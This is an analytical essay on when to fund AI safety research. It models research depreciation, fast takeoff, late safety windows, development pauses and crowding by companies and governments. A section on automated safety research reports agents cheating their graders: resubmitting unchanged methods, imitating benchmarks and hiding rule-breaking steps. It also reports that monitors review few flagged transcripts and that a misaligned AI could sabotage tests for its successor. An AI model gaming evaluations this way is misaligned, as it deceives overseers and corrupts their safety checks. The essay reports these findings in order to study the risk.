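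Ord weighed nearsightedness against several effects that make early labour more valuable. Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and correcting its direction, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and other lasting improvements that need little upkeep. Growth includes investment and movement-building. Investment returning a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement-building can be much faster, but he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

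Serial depth is the need to finish one stage of work before starting the next. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they finish the ninth, and if safety research is similar, adding people in the last year will not help much. Ord was least certain of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to prepare, and only serial depth is a reason to begin the research itself. Money, political influence and committed supporters are also mostly unaffected by nearsightedness, because people can later direct them at whatever turns out to matter.

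### Two guesses and a hundredfold gap

Ord guessed that early research is worth less than a tenth as much as the work he compared it with, and that early growth or strategy work is worth ten times as much. If he was comparing both with later research, an hour of growth or strategy work now is worth at least a hundred hours of research now. He had measured neither figure. The ratio would be 9 if the true figures were a third and three, and 900 if they were a thirtieth and thirty.

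By 2026, he was stressing in *Broad timelines* that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work today. He thought that for some slow projects, this matters more than the chance that AI arrives before they produce results.

### From a tenth to a yearly rate

To put Ord's guess into a formula, we need to know how long research takes to lose nine-tenths of its value, and he did not say. If it takes ten years, exp(−10δ) is 0.1, so δ is about 0.23. But his essay put most of the AI risk 25 to 35 years away, and if the loss takes that long, δ is only 0.07 to 0.09. These rates are minimums because he wrote "less than a tenth".

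The table shows the break-even recruitment rate, m*, in the running example with g = 0.2. Recruits bring in others at the field's growth rate, except in the second row.

| Deadline | δ = 0 | δ = 0.03 | δ = 0.08 | δ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, in 10 years | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Certain, in 10 years, recruits bring in nobody | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| Certain, in 3 years | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
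| Even chance of 3 or 17 years | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| 10% chance every year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a certain deadline ten years away, raising δ from 0 to 0.23 cuts m* about fivefold, from one recruit per 32 person-years to one per 169. With the deadline three years away, it cuts m* only about 1.5-fold. At δ = 0.23, research done ten years early keeps 10% of its value, and research done three years early keeps half. Recruits' work loses value too, because most of it happens before the final year, but it loses only 47% with the ten-year deadline and 25% with the three-year one. The disadvantage of today's research relative to recruits' work therefore shrinks as the deadline nears.

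An uncertain deadline weakens the effect further, because the result depends mostly on the early dates. As before, nearsightedness has no effect if AI has the same chance of arriving every year.

Nearsightedness can even favour doing research now. Suppose AI's yearly rate of arrival is either 0.5 or 0.05, with equal probability. Raising δ from 0 to 0.23 then raises m* from 0.17 to 0.20. Each year without AI makes the slower rate more likely and lengthens the expected wait, so research done next year would probably be further ahead of its deadline than research done today.

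For a field-builder who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years (m = 0.05), the advice depends on δ only in the second row, where recruits bring in nobody else. There it switches at a δ of about 0.126, which means that research done ten years early keeps 28% of its value. People who think outside events drive the field's growth so have good reason to find out how fast early research loses value. In the first row, field-building is better at any δ, though by much less than Ord supposed. Even at a δ of 0.23, it is only about eight times as valuable as research, and making it a hundred times as valuable would take 0.6 lasting recruits per person-year.

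### Depreciation and other catastrophes

The spending model from Cook and Corlouer contains two yearly rates that look like δ. One is the 2% discount for other catastrophes, which depends on when AI arrives and not on when the research was done, since a nuclear war in 2035 would ruin work from 2026 and 2034 alike. If the deadline is known, this discount cancels out of the running example. If the deadline is unknown, the discount makes late deadlines count for less, which favours research now. For example, if AI has a 10% chance of arriving every year, a 2% yearly risk of some other catastrophe raises m* from 0.10 to 0.12. Adding the two discounts together would hide that they often push in opposite directions.

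The other rate is the 3% depreciation of research, which has the same mathematical form as δ but a narrower meaning. Cook and Corlouer had in mind findings that lose relevance as AI changes or that people forget. Ord also counted research that was on the wrong risk from the start, that others would have done anyway, or that would have been easier to do later. His rate should be higher for that reason, but the gap is very wide. At 3% a year, research keeps 74% of its value after ten years and takes 77 years to fall to a tenth of it.

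Cook's 90% range for depreciation, 1 to 20% a year, just excludes 23% and comfortably includes 7 to 9%. His default of 3% looks low by his own reasoning. He guessed that 1 to 30% of the research on current large language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. Over the 28 years from 2022, that implies a loss of 4 to 16% a year. The post counts 38 years, which makes the loss look slower. More general research may last longer, which would justify a lower figure for the field as a whole. But the published sensitivity tests keep depreciation at 3%, so readers cannot see how much it matters.

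The Oxford guesses that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 imply an even slower loss. If the typical wait is 10 years for early AI and 45 years for late AI, the median relevance ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a δ of about 0.01. Published guesses of roughly the same quantity differ by a factor of about 20.

### How early safety research has aged

Some early work has lasted well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems: side effects, reward hacking, supervision that takes too much time or money to do often, unsafe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted, and researchers still study it under that name. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised the list and added problems such as unexpected abilities in very large models. *Concrete Problems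 in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original definitions to real cases and looked for aspects that the definitions missed. But deciding which problems to study is close to what Ord called course setting, so the list's survival doesn't contradict his advice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs, is a better test because it is a specific technique. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that researchers introduced it for games and robots in 2017 and popularised it for summarising text in 2020. Developers of large language models now rely on it, so by that measure it kept its value. But one of the people who developed it thinks that others would definitely have done so sooner or later, which is one of Ord's kinds of waste. He defends the early start because it let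 researchers move on to harder problems sooner, but concedes that most of the follow-up techniques did not work well until models were larger. A critic argues that RLHF also made chatbots commercially viable and so sped up the race to build AI. If so, part of its early value was negative, which δ cannot represent.

Other work produced little. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI that would avoid gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments behind modern machine learning. Soares did not know whether it failed because of poor execution, a hard subject or a flawed theory. The cause matters for δ, which compares early research with the same research done later, because later researchers would also fail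 if the problem were simply too hard. Soares also thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before AGI, which is closer to a problem of serial depth.

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal view, the institute's earlier work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, was a "slam dunk at the time" and had shaped how people discuss agency. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but yielded essentially nothing. The employee was answering a question about why anyone should donate, so the admission of failure is more credible than the praise.

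Topic counts give a broader picture, though changes in share can mislead. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. But the 2020 total was only about 35 papers. The shares imply that agent foundations grew from about six papers to eight, and interpretability from about 20 to more than 400. Researchers clearly still think interpretability is worth studying, but these counts don't show whether they still use the findings of 2020.

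Citations measure that more directly. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. About 62% of the papers they cited came from the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. If citations fall exponentially with age, both figures imply a rate of decline of 0.18 or 0.19 a year, not far below the 0.23 from Ord's guess.

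However, growth could explain most of that decline. In a growing field most papers are recent, so most citations go to recent papers even if the old ones are just as useful. The number of papers accepted at the conferences that Silva covers grew at a rate of about 0.21 a year between 2020 and 2025. If a field had always grown that fast, its average paper would be less than five years old. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) reports that the average age of references across several AI subfields fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, and attributes the fall to faster production of new knowledge. But *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that the share of citations going to papers over ten years old has fallen 12.8% from its peak in NLP, against 2.2% in other fields.

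Papers from 2025 on reward models, the part of RLHF that scores a system's outputs, cite work that is 3.6 years old on average, though 62% of it is less than two years old. If citations declined with age at a steady exponential rate, that 62% would imply an average age of about two years, so a minority of much older papers must be raising the average. This suggests that researchers drop most work quickly and keep using a few papers for a long time. A single rate can describe the average of such a field but is a poor guide to the prospects of any one project.

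Citations also measure attention better than usefulness. Gehrmann ran a three-year-old tool for judging translations on a newer reward-model test, where researchers had not tried it. On difficult translations from English into Chinese it scored 86, against 80 for the much larger GPT-4o, though it did worse on translations into English. A neighbouring field had overlooked this useful work. Citations also commonly overstate usefulness. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that as AI papers age, a smaller share of their citations treat them as a foundation for new work.

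A fairer test of δ would be to take a random sample of safety projects from 2015 and estimate how much the same work would have contributed in 2025. The early projects should be worth about a tenth as much on average under the ten-year reading of Ord's guess, and about three-quarters as much with 3% depreciation. A handful of well-known successes and failures is consistent with either figure.

### What early research teaches

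Early research may be valuable even if its results don't last. A reader of Ord's essay compared such research to agile software development, in which a team tries something, sees how it works and decides where to go next, instead of starting with a grand plan. The reader also said that a movement might break up before the ideal time for research arrives, and that an excellent AI researcher should probably do research rather than recruit.

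Ord had already accepted part of this. He wrote that some early research might be necessary to learn whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect or to keep a movement going. But he counted those benefits as course setting and growth, so he thought they left the overall picture unchanged. This keeps his categories distinct but makes the practical advice somewhat less useful, because the researcher does the same work whatever we call the benefit. It also makes the theory hard to test if we can call any early research preparation once it proves useful.

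In the running example, the case in the table least favourable to research has a ten-year deadline and a δ of 0.23. There, research would match field-building that brings in one recruit per 20 person-years if a year of research by the whole field taught it enough to make its later work about 4% more useful. This assumes logarithmic returns, under which making all later work 1% more useful is worth as much as adding 1% more of it. Research could also close the gap by attracting people, but it would have to bring in one lasting recruit per 23 person-years.

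Both benefits depend on other people seeing the work. MIRI kept most of its 2017 project private by default, so outsiders could learn little from it except that it had not succeeded. Published research can help even after its findings are out of date. Cook and Corlouer note that work on today's language models could make later research cheaper by drawing talent into the field, although their default settings leave that effect out.

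## Fast takeoff and the time left for late safety research

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait only if researchers will have time to do the work later. The case for waiting therefore depends on a period just before the deadline when the danger is clear and AI systems can help with safety research. A fast takeoff would make that period extremely short.

### How a late window changes the value of early work

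Suppose the field has done R units of relevant work by the time the window would open. A fast takeoff leaves the total at R, while a slow one multiplies it by K. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of early work is worth 1/R if takeoff is fast and 1/(KR) if it is slow. If f is the probability of a fast takeoff, early work keeps on average

f + (1 − f)/K

of the value it would have with no late window.

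| Chance of a fast takeoff | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

With K at 10, raising f, the probability of a fast takeoff, from 10% to 50% almost triples the value of early work. That value can never fall below f, so knowing K is hardly necessary for someone who puts the probability at 50%, though it is still needed at 10%.

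The same set-up shows when a funder should save. Money kept for the window buys nothing if takeoff is fast. If takeoff is slow, let a saved dollar buy y times as much relevant work as a dollar spent today. Saving is better when

y > 1 + K·f/(1 − f).

With K at 10, y must exceed 2.1 if f is 10%, and 11 if f is 50%. Investment returns, better knowledge of the problem and help from AI all raise y, while difficulty spending the money quickly lowers it. But AI help also raises K, because much of the late work then gets done without the saved dollar.

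For field-building, the result depends on whether AI makes researchers more productive or replaces them. If every researcher becomes more productive, a recruit does the same share of the field's work in the window as before, and field-building loses almost none of its value. In this case, we multiply M in the running example by f + (1 − f)/K. With a 10% chance of AI arriving each year and K at 10, the break-even recruitment rate, m*, falls from 0.10 to 0.048 if f is 50%, and to 0.015 if f is 10%. Someone who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years should do direct work if there is no late window. If there may be one, they should recruit unless f is above about 52%. If AI systems do the late research alone and extra people add nothing, the window reduces the value of recruits and direct work equally, and m* stays at 0.10.

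### How long the window might last

AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up capability research too, which shortens the time left for late safety research. Suppose that at today's pace of capability research, the deadline would come N years after the first useful AI research assistants. If AI makes capability research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, those N years shrink to N/c, in which researchers can do N·s/c years' worth of safety research at today's pace. For example, if five years shrink to one, researchers still get five years' worth of safety work done if safety research also speeds up fivefold, but only one year's worth if it doesn't speed up.

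The AI Futures Project estimates that the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI would take 18 months at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of that period. In its main scenario, the leading company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three-quarters of the danger. Even an 18-month window could therefore leave very little time for safety research on the most capable systems.

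These estimates depend on each AI system helping to build the next one faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that AI companies have published on this. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code by November 2026. In August it "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. The companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. But they publish such figures voluntarily and each measures progress in its own way, so the figures are hard to compare or check.

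Much of the dispute is about bottlenecks. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers. Anthropic says that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make them up to five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues infer that each further step handed to AI brings a bigger gain than the last, and that competition will push companies to hand over the remaining steps.

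The same law also supports a more sceptical view. People still set the direction of research and make the main decisions about training and release, and these may be the hardest steps to automate. Automating 90% of a company's coding therefore does not automate 90% of its research. The workplace data that Naam cites against the shortest forecasts also suggest that bottlenecks remain. Someone who expects them to persist should assign a lower f, but should also expect less help from AI in the window, because safety research has bottlenecks too.

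### What automated safety research can do so far

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much safety research AI can already do. They gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, wrote up a new method before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, without showing the agent the test questions, and disqualified methods that damaged general ability.

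For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The methods that Chen and colleagues picked for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

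An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a full run of five agents costs at most $960, not counting the chips used for training. By comparison, eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The study's main limitation is that it covered only faults that already had public benchmarks, which let a program check whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers or finding information that a model has but does not reveal. Even on the measurable faults, agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally. By Amdahl's law, if half of the necessary safety work can be scored reliably and agents do that half instantly, safety research only doubles in speed.

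Late research also has to be trustworthy. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the study's 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitors noticed, on tasks with clear rules and automatic scores, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would cheat in research that nobody can score.

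Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity that AI monitors flag each week. They also note that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If an AI with bad goals did safety research, it could pass those goals on to its successor and sabotage the tests that would reveal them.

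We can include trust in the formula by counting only late work that holds up. If K is 10 and only half of the window's extra work is sound, the effective K is 5.5. If only a tenth is sound, the effective K is 1.9. In that case, with a 10% chance of a fast takeoff (f), early work keeps 0.57 of its value. That is slightly more than the 0.55 it would keep if f were 50% and all the extra work were sound. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely may therefore still have good reason to want research done early.

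### Spending money after a fire alarm

The window is useful to a funder only if spending can still help once it opens. Cook and Corlouer's spending model has an optional fire alarm, which reveals the exact date of AGI shortly beforehand and lets the funder spend part of its reserves. Compared with no alarm, a six-month alarm during which the funder spends 10% of its money raises the score by 36%, and a one-year alarm during which it spends 20% raises the score by 56%.

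In both runs the funder spends at the same yearly rate, so the comparison mainly shows the value of a longer alarm. Money matters far less. Cook and Corlouer expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the relevant systems, so they gave research spending an exponent of 0.05 after the alarm, down from 0.3 before it. Ignoring any effect of the existing stock, doubling the budget for a six-month alarm produces about 3.5% more last-minute research, while spreading the original budget over a year-long alarm produces about 93% more.

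Both runs assume that the alarm always sounds and is never false. If a fast takeoff cuts the chance of any alarm to 50%, the 36% gain falls to at most 18%. The inputs are also very uncertain. Cook's 90% range for the length of the alarm is one month to two years, and his range for the share of money the funder can spend in that time is 1 to 50%. He says that doubts about the alarm, assets that are hard to sell and slow transactions could keep the share low.

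Cook and Corlouer found that an alarm raised the funder's spending beforehand, although one might expect it to encourage saving. The exponents probably explain why. Halving the reserves reduces the funder's last-minute research by only about 3% and its last-minute influence by 7%. The best way to prepare for such an alarm is to spend before it, because research and influence acquired earlier make last-minute work more productive. Doubling the stock of either raises the output of late spending on it by 23%.

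Cook later suggested the reverse. In November 2022 he added a simulation to the post that varies nearly all the inputs at random and allows spending after an alarm. He noted that the recommended spending rate would probably be higher without post-alarm spending. He also commented that the spending rates in the post's main results, which assume no alarm, are probably too high if an alarm would bring many good opportunities. In the simulation, money has the same returns before and after the alarm. With the model's default exponents, halving the reserves reduces last-minute research by 19% and last-minute influence by 13%, which makes saving much more worthwhile. So an alarm favours early spending if late money buys little, and saving if late money works about as well as early money.

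The 36% and 56% figures are also unreliable because, as a reader noticed, the model's comparison of spending before and after the alarm depends on the unit of money. Ignoring the existing stock, research spending of $400 million a year produces results 4.5 times more slowly after the alarm than before it if we enter the amount in millions, but 1.3 times as fast if we enter it in billions. Cook replied that the main results avoid the problem because they assume no alarm, but these two figures do assume one. Cook planned to use a single exponent with a multiplier in future.

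Computing power may be easier to redirect at short notice than money. In Gan's scenario, a company that moves all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, learns 2.7 times as fast. Twenty times as much money after Cook and Corlouer's alarm produces only 1.16 times as much research. An AI company willing to reassign its chips could therefore do much more in a short window than an outside funder with a lot of money.

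### Pausing to lengthen the window

Several proposals from 2026 aim to allow more time for late safety research by slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project's options include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for published safety research, and a monthly cap on the existential risk that each company may impose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. The time available depends partly on rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

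In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that medicine could raise this to about 1,400 years with superintelligence, if the launch doesn't kill everyone. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some of them die in the meantime.

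In the simplest version, people die at a yearly rate of μ₀ = 1/40 before launch and μ₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards, while safety work lowers the launch risk at a rate u. Setting the gain from another moment's wait to zero shows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(μ₀ − μ₁)/(μ₀ + u).

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, u is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. In that case, people who start with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and those who start with 50% should wait over nine years.

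Part of Bostrom's argument for a late pause is a "safety windfall", the faster progress that becomes possible once AGI exists because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his examples, risk falls at 5 or 10% a year before AGI. Once AGI arrives, the annual rate is 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5 or 10% for another five years, and 2% from then on.

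If AGI is available immediately and progress in the five-year stage is 5% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends no pause for an initial risk of 1%, a pause of 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed stages ends, so their lengths mostly reflect how long Bostrom assumed the windfall would last.

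The windfall can even make it worthwhile to reach AGI sooner. In one example, society can skip up to five years of slow safety progress. If the initial risk is 50%, the best choice is to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 26%. If competition prevents the pause, the risk stays at 50%, whereas taking the five years without pausing would have lowered it to 39%. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage is only a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends.

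His advice also changes with the death rate. If, before launch, new medicine raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would rise from 6.3 years to 18. If the death rate doubled because near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

Counting future generations, which Bostrom leaves for other work, changes the result more. Suppose only humanity's survival matters, other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, and the initial AI risk is 20%. With μ₀ = 0.001 and μ₁ = 0, the threshold formula then gives a pause of about 33 years on the same safety schedule, instead of 1.3. Anyone who wants to minimise existential risk would therefore need to change the calculation before adopting his brief pause.

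### When safety research is less productive than expected

Bostrom's recommended pauses assume a known rate of safety progress, whereas Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to keep the combined danger from three companies below a ceiling of just under 5% a month, and to delay no stage of AI progress by more than a year. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI progresses at full speed.

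Without safety research, the final system in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. At most 30 months are available, 18 at full speed plus the one-year delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet the ceiling without delaying more than a year.

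Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive no service for 30 months.

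This pause comes at the start of the takeoff, while Bostrom's comes after AGI exists. Gan also calculated the best time for a one-year pause that moves only the computing power normally used for capability research to safety research. That time depends on whether stronger systems make safety research more productive and how much of the early knowledge still applies to later systems.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to pause | Fall in catastrophe risk, pausing at once | Fall in risk, pausing at the best time |
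|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting a long time before pausing is best only when both conditions favour it, and even then it gains three percentage points. Bostrom assumes a far greater change in productivity. In his examples, risk falls 11 to 23 times as fast just after AGI arrives as it did before.

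The models also differ on the danger during a pause. An AGI that nobody has launched adds no risk in Bostrom's basic model, but in Gan's model a company's most advanced system is dangerous even during a pause. As a result, from about month 16 in Gan's model, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good. Evidence from Pistillo and colleagues supports counting this danger, since about 30,000 AI agents were already doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

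Slowing down can also backfire if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, in Gan's scenario, forcing companies to do their research with older models would raise the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, because it prolongs the period when the systems are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start would still lower the chance by almost five points, because the company would have more computing power when it resumed and would pass through the dangerous stages faster.

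Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan's value for this productivity comes from fitting the model to another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Better evidence would be valuable before the window opens. If a regulator can rule out only productivity below 69% of Gan's value, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the policy needed to keep the two promises. If the regulator can rule out anything below Gan's full value, they lose 4.1%. In both cases, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if productivity is as low as the regulator allowed for.

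## Future safety spending by AI companies and governments

Philanthropists may pay for only a small part of the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives. AI companies already spend heavily on it, and governments can fund more or require companies to. This leads to crowding, where one party's spending is less valuable because others spend on the same problem or spend less in response. How crowding affects the best time for philanthropists to spend depends mostly on when companies and governments spend.

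### Outside money from year five

If companies and governments multiply the total work done before a deadline by K, then with logarithmic returns they divide the value of a philanthropist's next unit of work by K. If they had always done ten times as much work as philanthropists, K would be 11 for every deadline and no timing decision would change. Outside spending affects timing only when K differs between deadlines.

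Suppose outsiders in the running example start in year five and from then on do ten times as much safety work each year as the philanthropic field. For a deadline T later than year five,

K = 1 + 10·(1 − exp(−a(T − 5))).

With a at 0.3, K is 1 for any deadline in the first five years, 3.6 for a deadline in year six and 8.8 for one in year ten. To find the break-even recruitment rate, we divide the values of direct work and field-building by K before averaging over deadlines:

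m* = a·E[exp(−aT)/K] / E[(1 − exp(−aT))/K].

| Deadline | m* without outside money | m* with outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, in 10 years | 0.016 (one recruit per 64 person-years) | 0.016 (one per 64) |
| Even chance of 3 or 17 years | 0.078 (one per 13) | 0.18 (one per 5.6) |
| 10% chance every year | 0.10 (one per 10) | 0.26 (one per 3.9) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, log-normal | 0.009 (one per 114) | 0.043 (one per 23) |

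Future safety spending by AI companies and governments reduces the weight of late deadlines by a factor of up to 11. This weakens the case for field-building, because recruits do most of their work if the deadline is late. Without this spending, the expert panel's forecast implies that a field-builder who gains one lasting recruit per 20 person-years is almost six times as useful as someone doing direct work. With it, the field-builder is only about 1.2 times as useful.

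The amount of outside money has a fairly small effect on m*. With an even chance of 3 or 17 years, m* is 0.14 if outsiders do three times as much as philanthropists, 0.18 if they do ten times as much, and 0.21 if they do infinitely more.

The timing of outside spending matters more, because outsiders may start when the danger is near rather than on a fixed date. If they always start two years before the deadline, K is 5.5 for every deadline more than two years away, so it cancels out and m* doesn't change. The case for early direct work therefore requires more outside spending if AI comes late than if it comes early, not just a large amount by the deadline.

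### Research that others do anyway

Cook and Corlouer's spending model has no separate term for research that the funder does not pay for. They expect this to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. They reason that the funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule does not matter if there is a lot. They add that the funder's task may be to make the second case more likely.

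We can use their S-curve to test what happens in between. The table uses their medium difficulty level and shows the effect of outside work that adds to preparedness before AGI arrives.

| Preparedness added by outsiders | Chance of success | Value of one more unit from the funder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 22 units | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 44 units | 90% | 0.9 points |
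| 66 units | 99% | 0.1 points |

A moderate amount of outside work nearly triples the value of the funder's next unit of work, so the funder's schedule can matter most when outside work is moderate. Late outside help can also make late deadlines matter more, which is the opposite of the logarithmic result.

But outsiders may also compete with the funder for the same researchers and projects. With Cook and Corlouer's default exponent of 0.3, eleven times as much research spending in a year produces only about twice as much research, and an extra dollar buys 19% of what it bought before. If outsiders also bring the field to the middle of the curve, a dollar saved until they arrive is worth 2.8 × 0.19, or about half of what it would have been worth without them. On a hard problem, where the curve steepens more, it is worth 1.2 times as much as without them. Competition for researchers therefore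 favours spending early, even on an S-curve, because a dollar spent before outsiders arrive benefits from the steeper curve and avoids the higher price.

Cook and Corlouer suggest two rough ways to include outsiders without changing the model. One is to let the research stock grow by itself, as if outsiders built on whatever already exists, though the stock then explodes unless the user also adds diminishing returns. The other is to raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem. A 3% yearly chance would raise the rate from the default 2% to 5%, the highest they tested. Both changes favour early spending, but neither represents outside work that simply adds to the total.

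In a very different kind of model, the funder only speeds up progress that would happen anyway. If a grant brings a solution forward by six months, it helps only if AI arrives within those six months. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of that is at most about 5%.

### Spending as a game between funders

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should spend, doubted that Cook and Corlouer's optimisation suits every funder. He thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices do not affect AI developers' behaviour. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory. Such problems become very hard to solve as modellers add details, so Trammell uses a much simpler model in which funders with different degrees of patience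 pay for the same good.

A two-period example shows how patience matters. Two funders have 100 each to spend now or later, with logarithmic returns in each period. The patient funder values the periods equally and wants their combined 200 split evenly between them. The impatient one gives the later period a third as much weight and wants 150 spent now and 50 later.

If the patient funder ignores the other and spends half of its 100 now, the impatient funder spends all of its own 100 now, which produces the impatient funder's ideal split of 150 now and 50 later. If the patient funder saves everything, the impatient funder still spends all 100 now, because that is as close to 150 as it can get. The patient funder then gets its own ideal split of 100 now and 100 later, and neither has a reason to change its choice.

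In AI safety, a funder who expects AI late, like the patient funder, may do best to save while funders with shorter timelines spend. But if companies will supply the later money, that funder may do better to spend early. If companies will spend nothing now and 100 in the later period, the patient funder should spend half its money now. If they will spend 200 in the later period, even the patient funder should spend everything now.

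Trammell thought AI safety might well be close enough to having a single funder for optimisation to be the better guide, but he was not sure. Cook called the point fair and guessed that a single funder was a good enough description of the AI risk community, because its members share a goal. The project had begun with the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, which has pretty much one large funder, and he conceded that the description fits existential risk less well. He was also pretty sure that AI companies were not shifting effort from safety to capabilities because the community was working on safety. Even if he was right in 2022, the companies' own safety research still adds to the total, so his reply does not remove the weakness in the model.

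### Displacing, complementing and attracting outside work

By September 2026 there was a stronger argument that companies spend less on safety when philanthropists fund it. It assumes that a company funds safety until another dollar there earns it no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work has commercial value up to a point because it protects the company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. If a company would have bought 100 units of a kind of safety work and a philanthropist supplies 30 that it can use, the company buys only 70 and the total is still 100. The company can then put the savings into capabilities.

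On this argument, philanthropic funding for training current models not to take harmful actions adds almost nothing. Funding for more ambitious alignment research, policy advocacy and ways to verify an international treaty adds much more, because companies have little commercial reason to fund them. Under the same argument, though, some companies may fund safety beyond its commercial value, and people who care about existential risk may do the same job better, so displacement is probably incomplete even for commercially useful work.

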